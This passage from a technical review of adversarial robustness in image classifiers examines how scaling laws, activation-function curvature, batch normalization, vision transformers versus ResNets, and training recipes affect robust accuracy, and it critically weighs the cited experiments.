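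They then trained both networks adversarially. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the new network kept 40.4% of its correct predictions and NSGA-Net kept 47.1%, although the new network has 26.7 million weights and NSGA-Net only 3.4 million. The new network did better under L2 perturbations of length 0.5, keeping 71.0% to NSGA-Net's 60.8%. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed different training settings, which is plausible but untested.

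The experiment shows that the effect of architecture is hard to isolate at the usual perturbation budget, because ordinarily trained networks all score close to zero against a strong attack. Differences would be measurable with a much smaller budget, or by using the average distance to the decision boundary. Even then, a ranking of ordinarily trained networks might not predict which architecture gains most from adversarial training, which is usually what a builder needs to know.

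### Forecasting large networks from small ones

A researcher who can't afford to train many large networks may hope to predict their robustness from small ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried this for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when synthetic images resemble real ones more closely and would be zero for a perfect generator. One of their formulas for the test loss can be written as

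$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The fitted values were A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ϵ = 0.16. (This ϵ is an exponent, not a perturbation budget.) The loss mixes performance on clean and attacked images, and accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was close to 1.2575 − 0.7496L.

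By these numbers, progress would be slow. For a network with 267 million weights trained on 100 million images from the best generator Bartoldson and colleagues used (FID 1.65), ten times as many weights would add about 2.0 points of accuracy, and ten times as many images about 3.4. With unlimited weights and images, only the last term would remain, and accuracy would level off near 84% with that generator and near 90% with a perfect one. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their own largest training run.

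The formula implied that the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16, was too large for the computation used to train it, because the same computation covers fewer training images when the network is larger. Bartoldson and colleagues supported this by using the same computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about a point to 71.59%. With more computation, a network with 366 million weights reached 73.71%. This suggests that one reason bigger networks sometimes look worse in comparisons may be that they were trained on too little data.

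The 90% ceiling is much less certain, since it is about 16 points above the best model they trained. Another of their formulas, which better fits the runs with poor synthetic images, predicts a final loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, or an accuracy of about 87%.

Bartoldson and colleagues offer a separate reason to expect a ceiling. Three of the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. Some errors at 8/255 therefore reflect a flaw in the test rather than in the network. But the close match between 90.46% and the forecast is partly luck, given the size of the study and the range of the fitted ceilings. The attack was also aimed at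 the network, not at the three people, so their score does not measure how robust people are.

The forecast of slow progress has held so far. The best result in Bunzel's list from July 2026, from MeanSparse, is only 1.6 points above that of Bartoldson and colleagues, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks their network first. This tests the formula only weakly, because MeanSparse's gain did not come from more weights or data. Researchers may also have stopped scaling because the forecast made it look unpromising. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) cites 2024 work as evidence that scaling adversarial training is highly inefficient, and instead explores using more computation when a model answers.

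Later studies partly support this. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that, for networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, the benefit of more data eventually fades if the network stays the same size. The formula has the same property, since the A/N^α term remains however large D becomes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 existing image models and finds that the attack success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in weights and 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training images. The attacks included masks, corruptions and changes of style, with no perturbation budget, so the results do not test the forecast. Larger models also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), and the models differed in architecture and training method.

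Results from small networks can be used to predict how much robustness a family of networks will gain with scale, but they can be a poor guide to which design will be most robust at a larger size. Even within one family, Bartoldson and colleagues left out runs that combined fewer than 100 million weights with more than 10 million good images, because small networks did worse there than the formula predicted. (Including those runs barely changed the fitted values.) The ranking of designs can reverse as networks grow. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the ordinary WideResNet block was more robust in small networks, while a "bottleneck" block, which narrows the representation and then widens it again, was better in large ones. Peng and colleagues found that adding depth worked best when they expanded their network from 26 to 46 million weights, and adding width worked best from 46 to 104 million.

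Increasing size alone improves robustness less reliably in language models. Zimmerli and colleagues summarize earlier work that found larger models were not consistently more robust, and that attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did at a fixed model size. Larger models did benefit more from adversarial training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reanalyses data from Howe and colleagues, similarly finds that larger models need less computation for defence relative to the computation used in their original training. However, no model of any size reached the study's robustness target with a weaker form of adversarial training.

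## Activation functions and normalization layers

Activation functions and batch normalization layers can each change a network's robust accuracy by several percentage points, even though a different activation function adds no weights and batch normalization layers hold only a tiny share of them. Researchers disagree about why these choices affect robustness.

### The kink in ReLU

Adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to perturb the images and then to update the weights. ReLU can make both gradients misleading because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. If a neuron's input is −0.05, the slope is 0, so the gradient doesn't reflect that a slightly larger input would activate the neuron.

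Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, tested whether this matters by borrowing the slope of softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU:

$$\varphi_\alpha(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right)$$

With α = 10, the slope of softplus at −0.05 is about 0.38. In one experiment, ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet against a single-step attack with a budget of 4/255. The network always used ReLU to compute its outputs, but some runs replaced ReLU's slope with softplus's when calculating gradients.

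| Where training used the softplus slope | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The comparison is well controlled because all four are ordinary ReLU networks once training ends. Better attacks added 1.5 points of robust accuracy and better weight updates added 2.8, so weak attacks seem to be the smaller part of the problem. Training against two attack steps instead of one added only 0.6 points.

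When Xie and colleagues used softplus for the outputs as well, robust accuracy rose to 38.7%. Of the functions they tried, SiLU gave the highest robust accuracy, 42.3%. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

### How sharply the function should bend

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (March 2026) examines how smooth an activation function should be. The researchers measured how sharply a function bends by its largest second derivative, which is 0.5 for SiLU and infinite for ReLU. They compared three families of functions, each with an adjustable α. The first is softplus, the second is x/(1 + e^(−αx)), which is SiLU when α = 1, and the third is x times the derivative of the second. Their largest second derivatives are α/4, α/2 and α, respectively.

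They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each whole value of α from 1 to 50, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. At the same α, the three families gave quite different results. When plotted against the largest second derivative, the three curves nearly coincided for values below 15, and all peaked between 4 and 10. The peak was in the same range for WideResNet-28-10, for two other methods of adversarial training and for CIFAR-100. Each setting had only one training run, so the general shape of the curves is more dependable than any single score.

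| Activation function | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Second family, α = 14 | 7.0 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The proposed explanation is a trade-off. A function that bends too gently is almost linear, which limits what the network can learn. One that bends too sharply makes the loss change abruptly as the weights change, and earlier research links such sharp minima to poorer robust generalization. For a network with one hidden layer and squared loss ½(f − y)², the second derivative of the loss with respect to a hidden weight w is

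$$\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial w^2}=\big(v\,\varphi'(z)\,x_j\big)^2+(f-y)\,v\,\varphi''(z)\,x_j^2$$

where w connects input x_j to a neuron that receives z and has output weight v. The last term is proportional to φ″. In ResNet-18, the overall size of these second derivatives was smallest when the largest φ″ was between 4 and 10. But the researchers measured this only after ordinary training, so they did not show that the adversarially trained networks had the same pattern.

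They also did not vary curvature independently of the function's other properties. All three families satisfy φ_α(x) = φ₁(αx)/α, so raising α shrinks the whole curve toward the origin. The bend becomes sharper and narrower, and the function comes closer to ReLU everywhere. The researchers acknowledge that α also controls how differently the function treats positive and negative inputs. Comparing three families helps, but functions with the same largest second derivative have bends of similar width even across families.

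The same identity weakens the first half of the trade-off. A network that uses φ_α can use φ₁ instead and compute the same function if its first-layer weights and all hidden-layer biases are multiplied by α and its last-layer weights are divided by α. (With batch normalization, those layers' learned scales and shifts are changed instead.) A gentle bend therefore doesn't limit what the network can represent, though it may limit what training finds from the usual initialization. The rescaling also changes the second derivatives with respect to the weights without changing the function, so comparing them across values of α is not quite fair. A useful control would be to rescale the initial weights to cancel the change in α. If the peak moved, the range from 4 to 10 would reflect the usual initialization more than curvature.

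Common activation functions don't follow the rule closely either. ELU bends more sharply than GELU and SiLU but is much less robust. SiLU was 3.3 points less robust than ReLU on CIFAR-10, whereas Xie and colleagues found it 9.3 points more robust on ImageNet. They also found SiLU more robust than softplus with α = 10, whose largest second derivative of 2.5 is closer to the supposed optimum. The two studies used different images, networks and training attacks, and neither shows which of these differences reversed the result. The range is a reasonable starting point for tuning on CIFAR-sized images, but the evidence that curvature itself causes the differences in robustness is still weak.

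### Batch normalization and the 2019 evidence

During training, batch normalization standardizes each neuron's value over the current batch of images, then multiplies it by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. If a neuron's values on four images are 1, 3, 5 and 7, the mean μ is 4, the standard deviation σ is about 2.24, and the standardized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. So each image's result depends on the other images in the batch.

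A network in use may receive one image at a time, so batch normalization normally uses running averages of μ and σ stored during training. The layer then multiplies each neuron's value by the fixed number γ/σ and adds a constant. Folding this operation into the neighbouring weights and deleting the layer would leave every prediction unchanged. If batch normalization makes such a network vulnerable, it must do so by changing the weights that training produces.

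*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with and without batch normalization after ordinary training. VGG networks are stacks of layers without residual connections, and SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Network and images | Clean accuracy without / with | Accuracy under PGD without / with |
|---|---|---|
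| VGG8, SVHN | 92.6% / 94.5% | 27.1% / 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% / 88.7% | 52.9% / 35.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% / 95.9% | 20.3% / 14.9% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet (correct label in top five) | 90.4% / 91.5% | 32.8% / 22.0% |

In tests by Galloway and colleagues, batch normalization raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy every time, across architectures and random seeds. They used small L∞ budgets, 0.03 on standardized pixel values and 0.01 for ImageNet, and did not intend the tests as a formal security evaluation. They also argue that batch normalization confounded earlier work that found larger images inherently more vulnerable. When they replaced batch normalization with weight decay, the relationship between vulnerability and image size disappeared.

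Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the loss of robustness:

| Explanation | Internal change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted statistics | An attack changes the mean and spread of a neuron's values, so the stored ones no longer fit | Updating the stored values should restore robustness |
| Fragile features | The network depends more on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse | The loss should shrink if the training images contain few such patterns |
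| Lipschitz growth | Layers enlarge small differences, and the enlargements multiply | The loss should grow with depth |

### Shifted statistics

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, tested the first explanation without retraining. They replaced the stored mean and standard deviation with values calculated from the batch of attacked images. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.02 rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 4.4% to 19.0%.

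These gains are large, but they may come partly from disrupting the attack. A perturbation computed using the stored statistics is no longer tailored to the network once those statistics are replaced. A fairer test updates the statistics first and then computes a new attack against the updated network.

In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) ran this test on a ResNet-20. They passed adversarial examples through the network to update its stored statistics, kept everything else fixed, and ran AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy stayed below 1%, and smaller budgets gave no improvement.

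Other kinds of normalization provide further evidence that shifted statistics aren't the main cause of the lower robustness, though they may contribute to it. Layer, instance and group normalization calculate their statistics from each image separately, so they have no stored values for an attack to invalidate. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, tested all three, along with batch normalization, on seven combinations of network and dataset. Every kind lowered robustness in every combination. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25 was 29.2% without normalization, 9.2% with batch normalization and 6.4% with group normalization.

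### Fragile features

Benz and colleagues favour the second explanation. In their view, normalization makes fragile features (the non-robust features of Ilyas et al.) easier to learn, which raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness.

Experiments with altered training data are better evidence of fragile features than low robust accuracy is. Fragile features are defined by an attack's success, so using low robust accuracy as evidence of them would be circular. Networks without batch normalization had difficulty learning from a dataset that contained mainly fragile features. When robust and fragile features were associated with conflicting labels, a network learned the robust ones first and partly forgot them as it learned the fragile ones.

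Benz and colleagues also compared the input gradient at each image with the gradient at a slightly noisy copy. The two gradients were less similar in networks with batch normalization than in networks without it, which shows that batch-normalized networks' gradients change more quickly near the images. This is consistent with greater use of fragile features, but also with other explanations.

### Lipschitz growth with depth

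Galloway and colleagues noted that their results were consistent with earlier theory that batch normalization makes gradients grow exponentially with depth at the start of training. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) later proved a related result about the Lipschitz constant.

They represent a batch as a matrix X with one row per image and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix W, which preserves all distances, and then divides every column by its length. The basic version leaves out the activation function and the subtraction of the mean. For k images and k features, with k ≥ 2, there are positive constants C and κ such that, for every depth m, some choice of orthogonal weights gives

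$$\mathrm{Lip}(F_m)\;\ge\; C\,e^{\kappa m}$$

where F_m is the whole network, viewed as a function of the batch.

The proof compares two nearly identical batches, X and Y. In Y, one column is a combination of the others, so Y does not have full rank. X barely has full rank. For example, with two images and two features, the first feature in X has the values (1, 0.01) on the two images and the second has (1, −0.01). In Y, both features have the values (1, 0). W replaces features a and b with 0.8a + 0.6b and 0.8b − 0.6a. In X, the new features are (1.4, 0.002) and (0.2, −0.014). The second is short, so dividing it by its length magnifies it to about (0.998, −0.070). In Y, dividing the new features by their lengths returns both to (1, 0). The distance between the two batches has grown from 0.014 to 0.070, about fivefold, although W preserved it.

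With suitable weights, further layers keep separating the columns of X until they are nearly perpendicular. The columns of Y stay parallel, because multiplying by an invertible matrix and rescaling columns cannot raise a matrix's rank. The final distance between the batches therefore has a fixed minimum, even if the starting distance shrinks exponentially with the network's depth. Soleymani and colleagues also show that a linear classifier on top can give the two batches different labels. They extend the result to networks that subtract the mean and use ReLU, but their construction adds a constant shift that keeps every value positive, so the ReLUs have no effect.

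The theorem proves that such weights and inputs exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. When Soleymani and colleagues passed random pairs of nearby inputs through their specially constructed network, the distances between them hardly grew with depth, even at the 95th percentile. The theorem also requires each layer to normalize with the current batch. With stored statistics, an image's output doesn't depend on the other images, so the rank of the batch has no effect on it. A trained network may still have a large Lipschitz constant if a small σ makes γ/σ large, but the proof relies on a different mechanism.

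### The noise experiment

Soleymani and colleagues tested the idea on trained networks by adding four kinds of random noise of equal total size. The first changed every pixel independently. The second added the same random pattern to every row, and the third did the same to every column. The fourth treated the image as a matrix and changed only its singular values, which alters the strength of patterns already in the image without adding new ones. On a ResNet-56 with batch normalization trained on CIFAR-10, the fourth kind did much less damage than the other three.

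This agrees with their prediction that new directions in the input do the most harm, but the experiment is only loosely connected to the theorem. The theorem's matrix is a batch of images, while the experiment's is the pixel grid of a single image. Row and column noise also caused heavy damage, though each adds a matrix of rank one and often left measures of the image's rank unchanged or lower. A simpler possible explanation is that changing the strength of existing patterns resembles changing the contrast, which classifiers may tolerate with or without normalization.

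Comparisons with matched networks that lack batch normalization are therefore the most useful part of the experiment, but they cover only small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, tested with non-adversarial noise. Networks with batch normalization often kept their accuracy under weak noise and then lost it abruptly as the noise grew, while those without it usually declined more gradually.

### Fragile features or Lipschitz growth?

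Galloway and colleagues trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10, and the robustness lost to batch normalization did not grow with depth. Batch normalization reduced accuracy under PGD by 15.0 points with eight layers, 9.9 with 11 and 11.8 with 13. They could not train deeper networks without it, but with it, networks of 13, 16 and 19 layers scored 28.5%, 28.9% and 30.0%. These results count against the idea that normalization reduces robustness by multiplying small differences at every layer, because the loss would then grow exponentially with depth. The range of depths is narrow, and the learning rates differed between networks with and without batch normalization, but exponential growth should still have been visible.

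A second experiment by Walter and colleagues fits both the fragile-feature explanation and the Lipschitz explanation. They took an ordinarily trained ResNet-20 and adversarially trained only its batch normalization layers, which hold 0.15% of its parameters. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.2% to 29.5%, compared with 41.6% for a fully adversarially trained network. When they adversarially trained the same layers on top of random weights, robust accuracy reached only 2.0%. The average multiplier γ/σ fell during the first run, and they infer that the layers had switched off some of the fragile features. However, multipliers closer to zero would also reduce the network's Lipschitz constant.

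Researchers could better separate the two explanations by removing most of the fragile features from a dataset, training networks with and without batch normalization on it, and comparing their robust accuracy. The gap should nearly close if fragile features cause it, but most of it should remain if the layers amplify any small difference.

### Batch normalization under adversarial training

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks with ordinary training, and the effect may be smaller in networks built to be robust. Benz and colleagues found that batch normalization had a limited influence in adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. This fits the fragile-feature explanation, since adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features whether or not it has normalization layers.

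In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that, on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, removing batch normalization from a ResNet-50 raised accuracy under PGD from 13.57% to 23.56% and clean accuracy from 59.28% to 74.06%. They trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, whose activations have different means and spreads, and they argue that one set of statistics cannot fit both. Training only on attacked images, as Mądry and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

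Mixed statistics probably don't explain all of the gain. Instance normalization never combines statistics from different images, yet Wang and colleagues found that switching to it brought only a small benefit. Their network without batch normalization also standardized each layer's weights to keep training stable, which may itself have improved robustness.

In the 2025 workshop paper *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, Zeise and Vlaar use adversarial training for only part of a network or part of its training, and vary how they optimize the batch normalization layers. Studies like this can show how much these layers matter during adversarial training. To test whether a robust network performs better without them, researchers would need to train matched networks with and without batch normalization on attacked images alone, then evaluate both with AutoAttack.

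## Separating architecture from training recipe

Designers usually tune a training recipe for each architecture, so comparing two architectures often means comparing their recipes too. This confounding is central to a dispute over whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks.

A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, slides small filters across the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer uses attention, which updates the representation of each image patch with a weighted mixture of information from the others. The two families also differ in ways unrelated to attention. Transformers normally use the smooth activation function GELU instead of ReLU. Researchers train them with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and with stronger data augmentation,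 which alters or blends the training images at random.

### Public networks and very small budgets

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) compared networks with publicly available trained weights, none of which had adversarial training. Under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one level in an 8-bit image, the transformer ViT-S/16 had a robust accuracy of 48.1% on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 scored 13.2%, and the best convolutional network scored 21.6%. At a budget of 0.01, none of the networks scored above 0.1%.

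ViT-S/16 is about twice the size of the ResNet-50 and was pretrained on 14 million extra images. Neither difference seems to explain the gap. A ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images scored only 8.1%, while a transformer with 22 million weights and no extra images scored 43.1%. But attention alone doesn't explain it either, since Swin-S, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, scored 7.9%.

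Shao and colleagues argue that convolutional networks depend more than transformers on fine detail, such as thin edges, which a small perturbation can easily change. They computed PGD perturbations and kept only the fine part or only the coarse part. With the fine part, raising the perturbation budget from 0.001 to 0.01 cut accuracy from 47.7% to 3.3% for ResNet-50 and from 66.3% to 33.4% for the transformer ViT-B/16. With the coarse part, both networks lost about 16 percentage points.

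If so, the usual attacks may favour transformers, because these attacks mostly change fine detail. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, tested this with attacks on an image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves. An attacker can change each wave's strength (its magnitude) or position (its phase). Pixel attacks were the most effective against ResNets, while phase attacks were the most effective against most of the transformers. At strengths where attacks usually succeeded, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel attacks but less robust to magnitude and phase attacks. These rankings changed for perturbations averaging about one level per pixel or less.

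### The GELU swap

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained their own ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, and their own DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million, for 100 epochs (passes over the data) each. After ordinary training, the two were almost equally accurate on clean images. Under AutoAttack at Shao and colleagues' budget of 0.001, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and ResNet-50 scored 17.8%. The gap was about four points, compared with about 30 between the public versions of similar networks.

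At the more usual budget of 4/255, both scored zero. Bai and colleagues then adversarially trained the networks at that budget, using a single gradient step to create each perturbation:

| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

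Changing only the activation function of the ResNet-50 removed the transformer's entire robustness advantage of about nine points (first and last rows), probably because smooth functions give adversarial training more useful gradients. This is strong evidence that a network doesn't need attention to reach DeiT-S's level of robustness.

The near-perfect tie is weaker evidence that the two architectures are equally robust, because their training recipes still differed. The ResNet-50s used SGD, a learning rate that fell in steps and no strong augmentation. DeiT-S used AdamW, a smoothly falling learning rate and three kinds of strong augmentation, which Bai and colleagues had to phase in over the first ten epochs to stop training from collapsing.

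Bai and colleagues also swapped the recipes. With the convolutional recipe, DeiT-S scored 31.9% under 100-step PGD, about eight points below the ResNet-50 with GELU. Adversarial training of a ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW and became very unstable with strong augmentation. Each architecture therefore looks better under its own recipe. Shao and colleagues defend comparing separately tuned networks because a shared recipe can favour one architecture.

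The GELU swap may not carry over to other settings. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was slightly less accurate under ten-step PGD with GELU (52.21%) than with ReLU (53.58%).

### Aligned training with the opposite result

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, also aligned their training settings but concluded that transformers are more robust to adversarial attacks. They trained 49 architectures on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same augmentation and learning-rate schedule, though they used SGD for convolutional networks and AdamW for transformers.

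| | Shao and colleagues | Bai and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Public, separately tuned | Two, similar in size | 49, trained alike |
| Data augmentation | Varies | Stronger for the transformer | The same |
| Adversarial training in the main comparison | No | Yes, one step | No |
| L∞ budget that separates the networks | 0.001 | 4/255 (0.016) | 0.5/255 (0.002) |
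| More robust family | Transformers | Neither, after the GELU swap | Transformers |

Differences in perturbation budget and training explain most of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues tested nine attacks and counted an image as robust only if all nine failed on it. By this measure, ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% at their smallest budgets and 0.06% at the middle ones, which include 2/255 for L∞ attacks. Their ranking therefore describes ordinarily trained networks under tiny perturbations. Bai and colleagues also found the transformer slightly ahead in that setting, but their claim of equality concerns adversarially trained networks at a budget eight times as large.

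Even among ordinarily trained networks, the robustness ranking changes with the attack and its strength. Tang and colleagues found DeiT more robust than ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, under PGD at 0.5/255, but less robust at 2/255. ViT did better than ResNet under AutoAttack but worse under a single-step attack. Training ViT-B/16 with a recipe designed for transformers, instead of the shared one, raised its clean accuracy from 66.7% to 75.1% but lowered its score at the smallest budgets from 22.3% to 18.7%.

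In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues found that transformers gained more robustness from adversarial training than convolutional networks did. They kept each architecture's usual activation function, so some of the transformers' advantage could come from GELU, as it did for DeiT-S.

### Early stopping, weight decay and batch size

Some ordinary training settings affect robustness as much as the choice between a ResNet and a transformer. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Robust accuracy on the training images kept improving, so the robust generalization gap widened. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, further training cut an existing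 network's robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

Keeping the best checkpoint from plain PGD training matched nearly all the gains that newer algorithms had reported over it. TRADES, the best known of these, had reported 56.6% robust accuracy, but that result depended on stopping early. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, it scored 49.4%. They also checked that the benefit did not come from choosing a checkpoint on the test images. For a ResNet-18, choosing it with 1,000 held-out images instead lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. Larger networks still overfitted, but they had higher robust accuracy both at their best and at the end of training.

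Pang and colleagues then looked at the settings behind 21 published methods of adversarial training. Weight decay ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0005, batch size from 32 to 256 images, and training length from 30 to 300 epochs. They varied settings like these on CIFAR-10, keeping the best checkpoint each time. For WideResNet-34-10, weight decay had a large effect:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
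|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |

Robust accuracy varies by 5.8 points across the weight decay values, compared with 0.9 points under AutoAttack for the redesigned WideResNet of Huang, Wang and colleagues. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so a researcher who tuned weight decay on clean images would miss the effect. Networks with less decay overfitted sooner, but this does not fully explain the difference, because 0.0005 remained the best value when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting began.

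Batch size seemed to matter about as much, but most of its apparent effect came from leaving the learning rate unchanged. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced the same network's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%. Larger batches mean fewer weight updates per epoch, and when Pang and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, accuracy recovered to 55.49%.

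These measurements date from 2020, and current practice accounts for some of them. Recent studies routinely stop training early, and some tune weight decay for each network. But the older comparisons are still in the literature, and any differences of two or three points they report between architectures could easily come from the training recipes.

### When a choice helps under one recipe and hurts under another

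Using the same recipe for every network doesn't fully solve the problem, because the effect of one choice can depend on another, which statisticians call an interaction. Pang and colleagues' TRADES results include a small example, in which they doubled the width of WideResNet-34-10 at two settings of weight decay. The scores are robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Weight decay | Normal width | Double width | Effect of doubling |
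|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 51.54% | 50.59% | −0.95 points |
| 0.0005 | 53.80% | 54.39% | +0.59 points |

A researcher who used only the first recipe would conclude that extra width reduces robustness, and one who used only the second would conclude the opposite. The average effect, −0.18 points, does not match the effect under either recipe. To detect the interaction, a researcher has to train all four networks and compare the two effects, which here differ by 1.54 points.

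This reversal may not be real. With 10,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about half a point, before counting differences between training runs. The reversal also depends on which statistics the batch normalization layers use while the training attacks are created. In these four networks, the layers used their stored statistics. When Pang and colleagues used the current batch's statistics instead, the wider network scored slightly higher at both settings.

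Other interactions are much larger. Tang and colleagues found that switching from SGD to AdamW raised the accuracy of MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%. The same switch usually made ordinary ResNets less robust. Pang and colleagues also found that it lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 42.39%. That network still trained successfully with AdamW, so a ResNet does not always collapse as Bai and colleagues saw.

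### Taking a complex defence apart

Published defences often combine several changes, which raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) tried to find out which parts of a defence called DyART make it work. DyART trains a network to increase its margins, the distances from images to the decision boundary. It builds on a simpler method by Elsayed and colleagues, which estimates each margin as

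$$R(x)\approx\frac{z_y(x)-z_{y'}(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x)-\nabla_x z_{y'}(x)\|_1}$$

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_{y′} that of a rival. The estimate divides the gap between the logits by how fast an L∞ attacker can close it, and the training loss penalizes margins that are too small. DyART makes several changes to this method. It begins with a period of ordinary training, penalizes the smallest margins exponentially, locates the boundary with the FAB attack, smooths the boundary to save computation, and calculates more accurately how each weight affects the margin.

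Brooks and colleagues added most of these parts to the simpler method, using a VGG-16 network, and tested each version on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The PGD column gives results against AutoAttack's version of PGD with cross-entropy loss.

| Training method | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Simple margin method | 14.29% | 0% |
| With ordinary training first | 27.64% | 0% |
| With ordinary training first and exponential penalty | 26.78% | 0% |
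| The same, with the penalty weighted 40 times as heavily | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Simple method with FAB | 5.40% | 0% |
| Simple method with FAB and smoothed boundary | 25.70% | 0% |
| Full DyART | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Under PGD alone, the fourth version looks much better than full DyART, but AutoAttack breaks it almost completely. A gap this large is a typical sign of gradient masking. Brooks and colleagues conclude from the PGD scores that the exponential penalty and the initial ordinary training are very beneficial, but the AutoAttack scores give almost no support for either one on its own. Even under PGD, the exponential penalty brought no gain until Brooks and colleagues raised its weight from 25 to 1,000, and they did not try the heavier weight with the original penalty.

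They attribute DyART's success under AutoAttack to its more accurate calculation of how the weights affect the margins. This is plausible, since every partial version lacked that calculation, but each also lacked at least one other part. The parts might work only in combination. Removing one part at a time from full DyART would test this better, because removing a part that the others depend on would cause a large drop in robustness.

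### Tuning every network separately

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) addresses unequal recipes differently, by tuning the settings separately for each combination of choices. The study covers 40 pretrained networks, two forms of adversarial training, three ways of adapting the networks to new images, and six small image datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations. The tests cover clean images, ordinary corruptions, and AutoAttack under three norms, including L∞ at 4/255.

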